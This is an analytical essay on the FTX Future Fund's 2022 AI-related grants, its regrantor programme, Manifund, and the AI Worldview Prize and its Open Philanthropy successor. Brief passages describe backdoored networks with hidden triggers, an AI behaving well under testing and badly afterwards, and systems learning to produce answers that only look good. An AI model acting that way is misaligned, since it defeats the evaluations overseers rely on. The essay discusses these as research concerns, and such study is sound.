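| Apart Research | $95,000 | Starting an AI safety organisation |
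| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Prizes for finding hidden behaviour in neural networks |

The fund expected Elicit to help with alignment by showing how people could supervise AI systems through their process. If a developer rewards a system whenever its final answer looks good, the system may learn to produce answers that only look good, and people will find this harder to notice as the tasks get harder to check. Under process-based supervision, the system works in steps that people can follow and judge one by one. A literature search suits this approach because it breaks down into finding papers, extracting their claims and comparing them.

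The argument that Elicit would make AI safer depends on step-by-step systems being nearly as capable as systems trained only on results. If they are much worse, companies have little reason to copy them. Even if Elicit succeeds, its net effect on risk is uncertain, because a better research assistant could speed up all kinds of research, including research that makes AI more powerful.

ML Safety Scholars taught machine learning, deep learning and technical topics in safety. If the course filled every place, it cost about $4,900 per student. Its effect on AI risk depends on how many students would go on to do useful safety research because of the course.

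Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge had to work out whether a neural network would suddenly change its behaviour under certain unknown conditions. For instance, someone can train an image classifier to work normally until a small pattern appears in the corner of a picture. Researchers worry that an advanced AI could similarly behave well during testing and badly afterwards. The organisers can score entries clearly because they know which networks they have tampered with. But a planted trigger may be easier to find than a harmful tendency that arose by itself in training, so success in the contest would be only partial evidence that the methods work on the real problem.

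The inverse scaling prize was for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, although larger models usually do better at almost everything. Such a task could reveal a flaw that more computing power would make worse, such as a tendency to repeat popular mistakes. Another $30,000 went to prizes at a computer vision conference for papers on resistance to adversarial examples. The judges favoured papers relevant to long-term threats over the usual work in that field.

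These competitions and the Minecraft contest together cost less than $500,000. They were far smaller than the alignment prizes on the fund's ideas list, and their questions were narrower, so the entries were easier to judge.

One AI regrant funded the AI Impacts survey, which repeated a 2016 survey asking AI researchers when they expected machines to outperform people at various tasks. The repeat would show whether researchers' expectations had changed. This was one of the easiest AI regrants to check, because it was clear whether the survey had been published. Its influence on AI risk would be indirect, through funders, governments and researchers who changed their plans because of the answers.

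Regrantors made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety. The fund also counted more than 30 regrants of $1,450 to $175,000 for training and career changes across all areas, and the two groups may overlap. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of AI safety research, or $12,500 a month. Andi Peng received $42,600 for four months of pay and computing costs for alignment work, or about $10,700 a month.

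A few months' work by someone new to a field may produce little of lasting value. The case for these grants depends on what recipients do afterwards, and a funder can do well even if most of the grants fail, as long as one or two recipients become important researchers. A regrantor who already knows the applicant has an advantage, because a student's short application contains very little evidence of what they will go on to do. But knowing the applicant also makes it harder to judge fairly.

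### The single AI grant chosen by staff

The staff-led channel made one AI grant, worth about $5 million, which the fund did not name in its June update. None of the five large staff-led grants it described was for AI. The Atlas Fellowship also received about $5 million, but it gave scholarships to talented high school students, so its grant was probably counted under "empowering exceptional people," where staff-led grants also totaled $5 million.

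The public grants list from late July does not settle the matter either. It includes about a dozen AI grants that did not come from regrantors, totaling just under $5 million, and the largest was Lionel Levine's $1.5 million. That total almost exactly matches the open call's AI spending, which leaves no room for a staff-led grant of the same size.

The best candidate is the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reports that the center received $6.5 million between May and September 2022, and that FTX's new management later asked about the money in court. That total could have included a $5 million award by mid-June and another payment later, but only the size and timing support the match.

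The grant to the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, is too small to be a candidate, since *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* puts it at $1.25 million. It is also missing from the July list. If the fund had approved it by mid-June, it was probably one of the unpublished regrants, because it could not have been part of the open call's AI total or the single staff-led grant.

The fund expected its staff to choose good projects but thought other funders would have supported most of the best ones anyway. On that view, an extra hour of staff time was worth less spent on AI than on recruiting another good regrantor.

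### The dispute over regrantors' names

The fund published the names of many recipients but not of the people who had recommended them. When a reader asked about this at the launch, the fund said it had no plans to publish the list for now. Another reader raised the issue again under the June update, wanting to look up the email addresses of every regrantor interested in, for example, epistemic institutions.

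Several commenters replied that a public list of regrantors would ruin the programme. Regrantors were supposed to use what they already knew about people around them, and a public list would overwhelm them with requests. One commenter feared that applicants would study a regrantor's entire blog to design the perfect proposal, and that friendships would suffer because regrantors would wonder whether people were being kind to them for the money. The commenter knew a former grantmaker who had left the work partly because of the flattery.

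Another worry was that a single regrantor could fund something harmful that everyone else had rejected. Suppose each regrantor has a 5% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one. If the founder approaches 100 regrantors who judge independently, the chance that at least one recommends it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The fund's screening could still stop the project, but it was quick and relied partly on what the regrantor had written.

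Commenters also mentioned the risks of nepotism, weak accountability and an advantage for those living near the right people, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. The fund screened for conflicts of interest, but outsiders could not check the screening without knowing who had recommended each grant. Secrecy also shut out people with no connections. The commenter who worried about flattery thought these risks were smaller, but pointed out that the open call had previously offset them by letting strangers apply.

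That balance was gone by June, when the open call and the public form for recommending grants were no longer available. A stranger with a good AI safety project had to hope that a regrantor would notice it, or go to another funder. One commenter recommended the Long-Term Future Fund, which had more capacity than most regrantors to assess people who wanted to train for AI safety research. A reader who had wanted some publicity was persuaded by this that the Future Fund's policy was reasonable.

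The commenter who feared flattery suggested a compromise in which regrantors could post anonymous descriptions of what they were looking for, with a form attached. Strangers could then have applied without learning whom to flatter. This would not have exposed nepotism, and if the forms were public, founders could still have tried one regrantor after another. The fund could have dealt with the second problem by showing regrantors one another's rejections.

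### Regranting after the Future Fund

The fund intended to run the regranting trial until October and then review the quality of the grants. In June it guessed that the programme should continue in some form. The $15 million for Longview Philanthropy was partly a test of regranting through a professional grantmaking organisation instead of individuals. The fund closed within weeks of the planned review.

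The program's clearest successor is Manifund, a charity that grew out of Manifold Markets, a prediction market company. Manifold had received a $1 million investment through a Future Fund regrantor, in exchange for shares that went to Alameda, and a separate $500,000 grant for charity prediction markets. Manifund credits the Future Fund with pioneering the regranting model, but its first regranting budgets came from $1.5 million given by an anonymous donor. Its staff said they hoped to avoid using the remaining FTX money for other purposes because of the ethical questions, but they did not rule it out.

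Manifund, by contrast, publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's written reasons, so that the public can comment and hold people to account.

Manifund's regranting programme is much smaller than the Future Fund's was. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had given away a total of $5.1 million in 331 grants by mid-2026. The Future Fund's regrantors had given six times as much by mid-June 2022. In Manifund's latest cycle, from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, 14 regrantors spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget on 146 grants, averaging about $14,000. Another AI safety fund, AISTOF, also makes grants through Manifund's site, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

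Most of the money in that cycle went to AI safety. Five regrantors gave $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. The largest contributor, Neel Nanda, gave $200,000 and said he had asked Forethought to apply. Joel Becker gave $150,000 on his own to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney. Other grants paid a few hundred dollars for a student to travel to a conference.

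At least one organisation, Apart Research, has relied on both programmes. A Future Fund regrantor helped to start it with $95,000 in 2022. When it was appealing for money to stay open in June 2025, four Manifund regrantors gave it about $115,000, most of it from Richard Ngo, who praised its approach of getting people to do hands-on experiments. Apart's survival for three years and its continued support from grantmakers are the kind of result the Future Fund hoped for, though its need for emergency money also shows that few larger funders had supported it.

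Publishing the reasons for grants reveals some conflicts of interest. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, she wrote that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. Thomas Larsen attached a conflict-of-interest note to his gift to Lightcone. Readers can judge how much these connections matter, which only the Future Fund's staff could have done in 2022.

Manifund's experience is weaker evidence about flattery. Its regrantors have kept giving under their own names, so the model can work with publicity, but the sample leaves out people who would have refused a public role. The sums are also much smaller, and people have less reason to flatter someone who usually gives $14,000 at a time than someone with a few million dollars to spend in six months.

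## The AI Worldview Prize

On 23 September 2022, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its beliefs about AI. By contrast, its open call and regrantors looked for projects that fitted those beliefs. Entrants for the prize had until 23 December to publish an analysis of when advanced AI would arrive or how likely it was to end in catastrophe. Unlike grant applicants, they had to show an effect only on the fund's own estimates.

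### Why the fund wanted critics

The Future Fund wrote that its interest in AI depended on "very difficult judgment calls" that others had not examined closely enough. It thought AI might be "a misguided sideshow", might deserve even more of its money, or might be as important as it believed but with different parts of the problem to work on. It strongly suspected at least one of these was true. Since the answer could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars, $1.5 million was a modest price for it. The fund had granted Lionel Levine the same amount for alignment research.

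The contest was also the fund's test of prizes, one of the four funding models it had planned to try. The team wanted to check some critics' claim that experts could easily explain what is wrong with speculation about advanced AI but find the subject too silly to bother with. A very large prize would give those experts a reason to respond. The fund would learn a great deal if they entered and won, but much less if they stayed away, since they might have disliked the rules, lacked the time or never heard of the contest.

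### The probabilities and how Beckstead reached them

The fund published three probabilities and the values that would trigger a prize. According to a footnote, the probabilities were Nick Beckstead's own and not necessarily those of his team or the donors.

| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
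| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

Beckstead asked entrants to imagine that for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. Under the contest's definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived once AI transforms the world as profoundly as it would in that scenario, even if people still do a few of the jobs.

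Readers asked how these definitions applied to edge cases. Beckstead told one that a future that is wonderful by today's standards would count as a catastrophe if it reached less than 1% of humanity's potential. He would not count a future that went badly because AI faithfully served someone whose values ignored animal suffering, though he agreed it would be "a really big deal". He also would not say that AGI had arrived if a person used AI to design a virus that wiped out humanity, but he probably would if an AI formed that plan and carried it out without human direction.

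Beckstead took the 15% largely from a report by Joseph Carlsmith, which breaks the argument for catastrophe into premises and gives each a probability. He found Carlsmith's estimates reasonable, though perhaps a little low overall. For the dates, he combined several considerations. He believed that computers would eventually do whatever brains can do. He started from a general estimate made before looking at the details of AI, and thought the best one was Tom Davidson's, which gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He also expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for some decades, and was extremely unsure how much computing power AGI would need. Progress in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, impressed him enough that he could not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no argument for such an early date had persuaded him to move far from his other estimates.

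Most of these reports came from Open Philanthropy, where he had worked before. He acknowledged this and explained that he thought the work was great and knew it well. The contest was therefore in large part an invitation to criticise another funder's research.

Beckstead considered the numbers fair betting odds and did not claim that any statistical model supported them. A commenter, Michael St Jules, pointed out that nobody could collect on a bet that humanity goes extinct. Beckstead agreed that one should imagine someone betting from outside the world.

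### How much evidence a prize required

Odds show how hard it was to win better than percentages do, because a move from 15% to 7% roughly halves the probability but looks small. A probability of 15% means odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.176, and 7% means odds of 7 to 93, or about 0.075. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the proposition is true divided by its probability if the proposition is false. To get from 0.176 to 0.075, an entrant needed evidence about 2.3 times as probable in a world without the catastrophe as in a world with it.

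| Starting point | Target | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe given AGI by 2070, 15% | 7% | 2.3 against |
| | 35% | 3.1 in favour |
| | 3% | 5.7 against |
| | 75% | 17 in favour |
| AGI by 2043, 20% | 10% | 2.25 against |
| | 45% | 3.3 in favour |
| | 3% | 8.1 against |
| | 75% | 12 in favour |
| AGI by 2100, 60% | 30% | 3.5 against |

If a test is right 70% of the time, whether or not the thing it tests for is present, one result from it has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. The Future Fund was therefore offering $500,000 for an essay as informative as one result from a rather unreliable test. For a ratio of 17, the test would have to be right about 94% of the time.

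The table also shows that, on the catastrophe question, a pessimist needed a case three times as strong as an optimist's to win the same $1.5 million. The fund did not necessarily favour optimists, since it set the thresholds at the points where it would spend its money very differently, and these need not be equally far from its starting estimate.

Greg Colbourn noted under the announcement that in May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate of catastrophe by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%. Carlsmith put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 65%, so his estimate given AGI had gone from roughly 8% to at least 15%, a change that requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. Carlsmith, the writer Beckstead followed most closely, had therefore just changed his estimate by nearly as much as was needed for the smaller prize.

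Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that an entrant had to cause, but not how large a change a good argument should cause. An essay usually rearranges known facts instead of reporting new ones, and Beckstead had already read most of the well-known arguments.

### The missing probability for 2070

A funder choosing between AI and pandemics needs to know the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, which the table does not include. The 15% applies only if AGI arrives by 2070, and there is no estimate of how likely that is. It must be between the 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and the 60% chance of AGI by 2100. The chance of a catastrophe from AGI that arrives by 2070 is therefore between 3% (0.15 × 0.20) and 9% (0.15 × 0.60).

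Beckstead's description of his reasoning narrows this. He pictured the yearly chance of AGI falling in a roughly straight line from 2022 to 2100, to about half its starting value. If the total chance by 2100 is 60%, the yearly chance starts at about 1%. The total by 2043 is then just under 20%, which agrees with his table, and the total by 2070 is about 41%. That puts the overall risk near 6%, not counting risk from AGI built after 2070.

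Because the overall risk is a product of probabilities, an entrant could change it a great deal and still miss every prize threshold. For example, an essay might have lowered the fund's probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 from 15% to 8%, and its probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 11%. If early AGI is as dangerous as later AGI, these changes would have cut the risk from AGI before 2043 from 3% to about 0.9%. The fund promised no set amount for such an essay, only prizes "of intermediate size" at its discretion.

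### The smaller prizes and the second jury

Entrants could also win without shifting Beckstead's view past a threshold. The fund offered $200,000 for an analysis that could become the new standard reference on one of the three questions, and $200,000 for the standard critique of its position. It named Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report among past works that would have earned the reference prize, and gave essays by Robin Hanson, Holden Karnofsky and Ben Garfinkel as examples of what might have won the critique prize. It preferred something short, although most of its examples are long.

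The fund guaranteed at least $50,000 each for the three entries that most informed its thinking and $15,000 each for the next three to ten, so it would spend at least $195,000. It might give fewer of these awards if people won the larger prizes. It would pay each of the largest prizes only once, and a person whose work moved several of the fund's probabilities might receive only the biggest award they had earned.

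The fund planned to have its judging checked by a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Good Judgment Inc was to choose the panel, which would look for entrants who deserved a prize but had not received one. Beckstead conceded that the superforecasters' record covered only shorter-term events, and described them as a "lay jury". If they thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the top prizes, which were $500,000 and $1.5 million, it would pay that entrant at least $200,000, for at most one entrant per question.

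### Can a funder judge its own beliefs?

Guy Raveh, a regular critic in the comments, thought it odd to spend so much on changing one man's mind when the prize could have gone to work that persuaded many people. The Future Fund answered that it did not present its judgements as authoritative. It used its own probabilities to decide where its money went, so it wanted those corrected. This answer is reasonable but does not address motive. In the announcement, the fund admitted that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI might be reluctant to discover that they had wasted it.

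The superforecasters only partly addressed this problem, because they would review entries that other people had nominated or voted up, mostly on forums whose users already worried about AI. The philosopher David Thorstad asked for judges who were less worried than the typical effective altruist, and suggested putting one of the superforecasters on the main panel.

Some people who wanted to enter had a more practical complaint. Habryka had begun writing a case that the risk was higher than 15%, but did not know whether he was addressing the points Beckstead was unsure about. He assumed that Beckstead had read the same arguments and disagreed because of some other, unstated belief. Beckstead pointed him to Carlsmith's premises and invited entrants to explain why those numbers should change. This helped on the risk question, where there was a list of premises to attack, but less on dates, where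 Beckstead said he trusted the overall shape of his estimate more than the reasons he could give for it.

The commenter nostalgebraist doubted that the fund was open to persuasion at all. Open Philanthropy had paid outside experts to review the reports Beckstead cited, and several had been critical, but neither funder seemed to have changed its view. Three academic economists had reviewed the final version of Davidson's report on explosive economic growth, and by this account two were strongly negative. One of them, Dietrich Vollrath, put the chance of such growth at "Like 0% low". The two reviewers who found little to disagree with included Leopold Aschenbrenner, who by then worked for the fund.

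Davidson replied that he had answered every review, and that critics of his other report, on the timing of AGI, had mostly objected to its false precision without saying whether the estimate was too high or too low. He was largely right about the timing report, because wanting a range of probabilities is no reason to move the middle of the range. The economists did reject his conclusion, but even they might not have won a prize. The contest defined AGI by whatever transformation cheap human-level AI would bring, so proof that such AI would bring little growth could have left all three probabilities unchanged.

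Yonatan Cale worried that if nobody found the right target, the fund might conclude that it was probably correct because it had offered $1.5 million and no one had found a flaw.

### Paying for disagreement and for persuasion

An analysis that confirmed Beckstead's numbers could not win the largest prizes. Charlie Dougherty compared this to journals that print only new findings. Pablo, another reader, argued that good confirmation is useful too. A funder that becomes surer of its estimates may give its money away sooner or stop running such contests. Beckstead replied that a prize for confirmation would be hard to explain simply, and that seeing the best opposing arguments was the main way to strengthen a view. People who agreed with him could still compete for the $200,000 reference prize.

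NunoSempere proposed that the fund instead pay in proportion to how far each entry moved its odds, in either direction. Under the fund's rules, someone who knew of evidence on both sides had a reason to leave out one side. Two entries might also together cross a threshold that neither would cross alone, or push the odds in opposite directions and cancel out.

Owen Cotton-Barratt defended large thresholds by arguing that a funder gains more from one big shift in its views than from many small ones. Suppose a funder thinks two scenarios are equally likely and splits its money evenly between them. If it becomes 1% more confident in one, it moves 1% of its money, and that money does only about 1% more good than before. A shift ten times as large moves ten times as much money, and the gain per dollar is also about ten times as large, so the shift is worth about a hundred times as much. A reader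 noted that the example assumes a particular rate of diminishing returns, but the general point holds for small changes. NunoSempere accepted the argument but replied that a funder should not always pay people for what it finds most valuable, since paying for information is harder to game than paying for changed minds. The fund left some room for compromise, as it could give partial credit when several entries together met a condition.

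The contest still rewarded arguments that changed Beckstead's probabilities, whether or not they were true. A forecasting competition usually waits for the event and pays whoever was right, but the earliest date in the contest's table was twenty years away. When asked whether a weak argument for a large change might beat a strong argument for a small one, Beckstead answered that the soundness of an argument would affect how far he changed his probabilities. That depended on his ability to recognize a bad argument on a subject where nobody can check the answer. Jay Bailey, who criticized the contest from an entrant's perspective, saw a similar danger for entrants. Half a million dollars might tempt a writer to believe something outside the fund's range, so he advised people to write down their own probabilities before looking at Beckstead's.

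### Questions the prize left out

The fund had suggested that it might be working on the wrong aspects of AI, but Michael Dickens pointed out that nobody could win the prize by showing this, or by showing that another cause mattered more. He also thought the fund had ignored the easiest way to change its mind. Lowering the fund's 15% estimate to 1.5% would be very hard. Convincing it that alignment would cost ten times more than it supposed seemed much easier to him, and would have the same effect on how much good each dollar did.

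Beckstead said the contest was an experiment and that he wanted to start with something the fund could explain and judge cleanly. That is a fair defence of a first attempt, but the omission weakens the contest more than its other faults do. The contest's stated purpose was to improve spending, and spending decisions depend as much on whether the problem can be solved as on how likely it is. The table even left out a danger the fund itself had listed beside loss of control, that a few people might use AI to seize lasting power.

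Grant Fleming raised a conflict within the rules. The fund would not reward work that was harmful to publish, and it asked people not to describe concretely how to build AGI. But one of the better arguments that AGI will arrive late is that current systems lack some essential component that researchers are ignoring, and an entrant would have to name that component to make the case properly.

### Whether anyone would read the entries

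The fund wrote in its fine print that it did not plan to read everything and would rely partly on people it trusted to flag what deserved attention. It would not explain why it had passed over an entry. A commenter, Finngoeslong, said this made entering less attractive and asked for at least a ten-minute skim by an intern. Finngoeslong added that half the winners of Open Philanthropy's recent prizes for new causes had received almost no votes on the forum and would have been easy to miss.

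Geoffrey Miller defended the use of votes and comments, arguing that many of the relevant experts used those forums and would spot obvious errors. Raveh replied that those experts mostly shared the fund's opinions already. Reading every entry would have been feasible. A thousand entries at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, about a month's work for one person.

Outsiders faced other barriers. Leon Lang objected to having to post on one of three forums, and Miles Brundage thought the announcement's phrasing and choice of sources would put off people outside these communities. The fund allowed itself two weeks to change its rules, and it did add a form for submitting work published elsewhere, which it would then repost. Linch argued that three months suited people who already had an argument or a draft, but that anyone starting from scratch needed six months or a year. The open call had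 drawn much the same complaint.

### What people entered

Entrants tagged their forum posts, and LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* tag collects them. These were the leading entries from the contest period, with their scores from reader votes about two years later.

| Entry | Author | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* | Katja Grace | 369 |
| *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* | porby | 325 |
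| *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* | Steven Byrnes | 195 |
| *AI Timelines via Cumulative Optimization Power* | Jacob Cannell | 139 |
| *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* | Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman | 133 |

The contest attracted disagreement from both directions. Grace, and Barak and Edelman, wrote against the usual case for catastrophe, while porby argued for an early date. The highest score went to Grace's sceptical essay, which counts somewhat against Raveh's fear about votes. But Grace was hardly unknown, since she co-founded AI Impacts, which had received a regrant from the fund that summer. She could still enter because the rules barred only the FTX Foundation's employees and the contest's organisers. Her success is weak evidence of how an unknown sceptic would have done.

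Entries also came from outside the forums. Sharan Babu submitted *AI Predictions* through the form, and the fund's staff reposted it. *AI Predictions* begins with near-term expectations, such as a surge within five years in models built for a few narrow tasks, which have no obvious bearing on any of the three probabilities. The blogger trevorklee published an entry on his own site that illustrates Habryka's complaint well. He did not know whether Beckstead had already allowed for the obstacles he described, and since the contest rules did not mention them, he assumed that Beckstead gave them no chance. One of the organisers replied in the comments, defending the practice of putting a number on AGI by 2043 but conceding that such a number is less scientific than the work of the United Nations' climate panel.

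### From the Future Fund to Open Philanthropy

The fund's team resigned on 10 November, just over halfway through the contest. Beckstead added a notice to the announcement, in a personal capacity, saying that payment now seemed very unlikely. He encouraged contestants to save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy would run in 2023. The fund never judged the entries, so its test of prizes produced no result.

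Open Philanthropy (2023) called its AI Worldviews Contest the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's prize. The contest accepted work first published on or after 23 September 2022, the day the fund announced its prize, so people who had written for the earlier prize could enter. The deadline was 31 May 2023. Open Philanthropy dropped the question about 2100, and essays had to address either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070.

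For its new contest, Open Philanthropy offered two prizes of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000, or $225,000 in total. The top prize was a thirtieth of the Future Fund's, but the total was slightly more than the $195,000 the fund had guaranteed, also for six winners.

Its rules dealt with several of the complaints from the year before:

- A screening panel graded every entry without knowing who had written it, and all entries made in good faith went forward. Judges then chose at least 24 finalists and six winners.
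- An essay could win by changing the spread of a judge's estimates, or by clarifying a concept, even if no central estimate moved. Changing beliefs counted for 67% of the verdict and clarifying concepts for 33%.
- The judges stayed anonymous, so that nobody could write for one person's opinions. They came from Open Philanthropy's global health team as well as its longtermist one.

The funder still judged its own beliefs, this time without an outside jury, and an essay on how hard the problem is to solve still had no obvious place. Entrants also learned less about whom they had to persuade, because the panel was hidden and could not answer Habryka's question.

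The panel did publish the range of its members' opinions. Their estimates for AGI by 2043 ran from about 10% to about 45%, the same two values at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. Their estimates for catastrophe ran from about 5% to about 50%, wider than the fund's 7% to 35%. Colleagues at one organisation, with access to the same research, thus differed by as much as the shift in Beckstead's view that would have won the prize. The thresholds were evidently within the range of what informed people already believed, and perhaps a private conversation with the right colleague could have changed an estimate by as much as a prize-winning essay.

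*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, an entry Ted Sanders posted in June 2023, fell well outside that range. It listed the events that would have to happen, including computing costs below $25 an hour and a huge expansion in chip and power production, and multiplied their probabilities. A reader objected that such events tend to happen together, so simply multiplying their probabilities gives too low an answer. The reply was that the paper had allowed for this, and that its forecast for chip production would have been much lower if it had treated that step as independent of the others. The objection does not apply if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, although people find it hard to raise their later estimates enough. Moving Beckstead from 20% to 1% would have required evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25.

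The essay's score also depended on the audience. It had 34 on the LessWrong tag page, far below the leading entries of 2022, and 98 on the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page, the highest of the entries at the top of that page. Jason Schukraft announced the contest's winners on the EA Forum on 30 September 2023.

### The 2022 numbers beside a 2026 forecast

Beckstead had to rely on general reasoning about hardware and brains. Forecasters now also have direct measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cut its estimate of the doubling time for that length from 5.5 months to 4, raising the implied growth from about 4.5-fold to 8-fold a year. The group brought its forecasts forward, largely for that reason and because newer models had done well.

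The milestone it forecasts is narrower than the prize's AGI. It is the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. This concerns one occupation in one kind of firm, while the prize's definition covered every job a person can do. A company might reach the milestone years before anyone built AGI by that definition, so the group's dates cannot simply replace Beckstead's.

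Spread evenly over time, Beckstead's estimates imply about a 5% chance of AGI by late 2027 and 10% by late 2032. He had allowed for some slowdown in the growth of resources going into AI. Systems that did all the programming at an AI company would push toward earlier AGI, and someone who expected them within a few years would have good reason to put the chance of AGI by 2043 well above 20%. Whether that estimate would pass 45%, the threshold that once carried a $500,000 prize, depends on how long automation takes to reach the rest of the economy.

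## What applicants were led to say about their impact

Suppose a graduate student in 2022 wanted Future Fund money to run a summer course in AI safety. In the open call, the student would have filled in a form for two reviewers, and would have done best by showing that the course could grow very large and that it mattered for humanity's long-term survival. A regrantor might already have known the student, and would have cared most about whether the student could run a good course. The Worldview Prize would not have funded the course, because it paid for arguments that changed the fund's probability estimates.

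The open call gave applicants several reasons to propose large projects. The form asked how much a project could spend each year at its largest. The Future Fund also did not accept requests below $100,000, because it wanted to divide the work with other funders and keep its own team focused. A student who needed $20,000 had to find a way to spend five times as much or apply elsewhere. Six of the 69 open-call grants were for less than $50,000, but applicants could not have known in March that the fund would go below its minimum. The fund also asked applicants for the most impressive thing they had ever done, which helped people with long careers.

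Recipients of regrants sometimes did not have to make a case for their impact. Braden Leach was offered funding to work on biosecurity because a regrantor had read his paper. Regranting relied mostly on one informed person's confidence in another, so any exaggeration was more likely to be about the person than about the far future. Ambition could also come from the funder's side. One regrantor told the Future Fund that the main value of the role was encouraging people to start projects, aim higher or change careers.

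### Large requests, forced connections and vague plans

The amounts applicants requested are the clearest sign that the fund influenced them. After its call for massively scalable projects, it received some requests for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Its minimum grantmaking for the year, across all causes and channels, was $100 million. The team wrote in June that it appreciated the boldness but was much more interested in projects that "start out no larger than they need to be" and grow once they show signs of success.

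The difference matters because the argument for funding large projects depends on testing them cheaply first. In a May 2022 essay on effective altruism's new wealth, MacAskill gave the example of a funder who makes 100 grants of $100,000, 99 of which achieve nothing. The last one reveals a project that can use $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the least good grant the funder would otherwise make. The tests cost $10 million and the discovery is worth an extra $20 million, so the funder comes out ahead. If each test cost $1 million, the funder would spend $100 million to gain the same $20 million. An applicant who began by asking for $50 million was therefore asking the fund to skip the cheap test that justified funding at that scale. The fund had made this mistake easy by asking all applicants how much they could spend at their largest scale.

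The team also complained that many applications seemed "shoehorned" into its areas of interest. It kept applications private, but some project pitches in the comments under the launch post show how this could happen. The founder of a project that gives books to small children in Berkeley argued that literate children will take a full part in the institutions and policies that shape the future. Another commenter, who was building an AI-driven social tool, said it would help well-meaning people work together and lead to a future of cooperation instead of one in which the top 1% rule everyone else.

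A funder could check the early steps in both stories by finding out whether the children read more or anyone uses the tool. The later steps are so general that they would fit almost any education charity or collaboration software. Both writers seem sincere, and both were describing work they were already doing. If they are typical, the fund changed how people described their projects more than the projects themselves.

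One of the team's most common complaints was that applications were vague. The team found first drafts and prototypes "much more interesting than abstract descriptions." A prototype is harder to exaggerate than a plan because the reviewer can look at it. But some good applicants could not have built one in three weeks, and the mathematician Lionel Levine was offering theoretical research rather than a product.

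The team also wanted effective altruists to propose work that was "less meta and more object-level", meaning fewer projects to support or enlarge the movement and more that tackle a problem directly. Applicants had some reason for proposing work to support the movement, since the fund listed effective altruism among its areas of interest and by June had given it more money than any other area.

### What entrants copied from the fund

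The public entries to the FTX Future Fund's project ideas competition show how people wrote when they wanted the fund's approval. The fund told entrants to copy the format of its own list, and several also copied its voice. The fund's sample entry, on detecting new pathogens early, ends with what "we'd like to see". Entrants who proposed an inquiry into the failures of the Covid response, limits on dangerous virus research, and a health service for people in important jobs also wrote that "we" would like to see these things.

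They also tended to stop at about the same point as the fund did. The table compares the three winning AI ideas with the fund's sample and two ideas about pandemics.

| Idea | Steps in the impact story | What still had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection centre (the fund's sample) | Scan wastewater and travellers' samples, find a new pathogen sooner, gain time to respond | Governments act on the alarm |
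| High-quality human data (Elizabeth Barnes) | Sell careful human judgements, let safety teams test ideas faster, lead companies to improve products through better alignment | Safety gains more than the power of AI does |
| Training data for alignment projects (Marc-Everin Carauleanu) | Supply data, remove an obstacle, draw in newcomers, speed up research | The research produces methods that companies adopt |
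| Realistic stories of the future (Mark Xu) | Write the stories, make readers feel how important this century is | Readers do something useful as a result |
| Less gain-of-function research | Get journals or funding bodies to coordinate against it, reduce the research, reduce the risk of a catastrophic laboratory leak | Laboratories stop and do not publish elsewhere |
| Inquiry into Covid failures | Find out what went wrong, learn how to handle the next disaster | Someone with power adopts the lessons |

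Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The entry about it was among the more concrete, because its author worked out that agreement among the publishers of *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* would cover all the journals in the top two tiers. The Covid entry was less concrete. One commenter thought such an inquiry would need official backing, perhaps from a pair of senators or a small European country, and another pointed out that the World Health Organization had already published a review.

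The AI ideas involve more steps between a project and its impact than the pandemic ideas do, and their missing steps are harder to check. Observers can see whether a government responds to an alarm, but whether faster alignment research makes a catastrophe less likely depends on which research speeds up, who uses it and how dangerous AI turns out to be. In March 2022, the fund was willing to pay $5,000 for ideas that left those questions open. That was reasonable for a list of suggestions, but applicants who took the list as a model would have learned to leave the questions open too.

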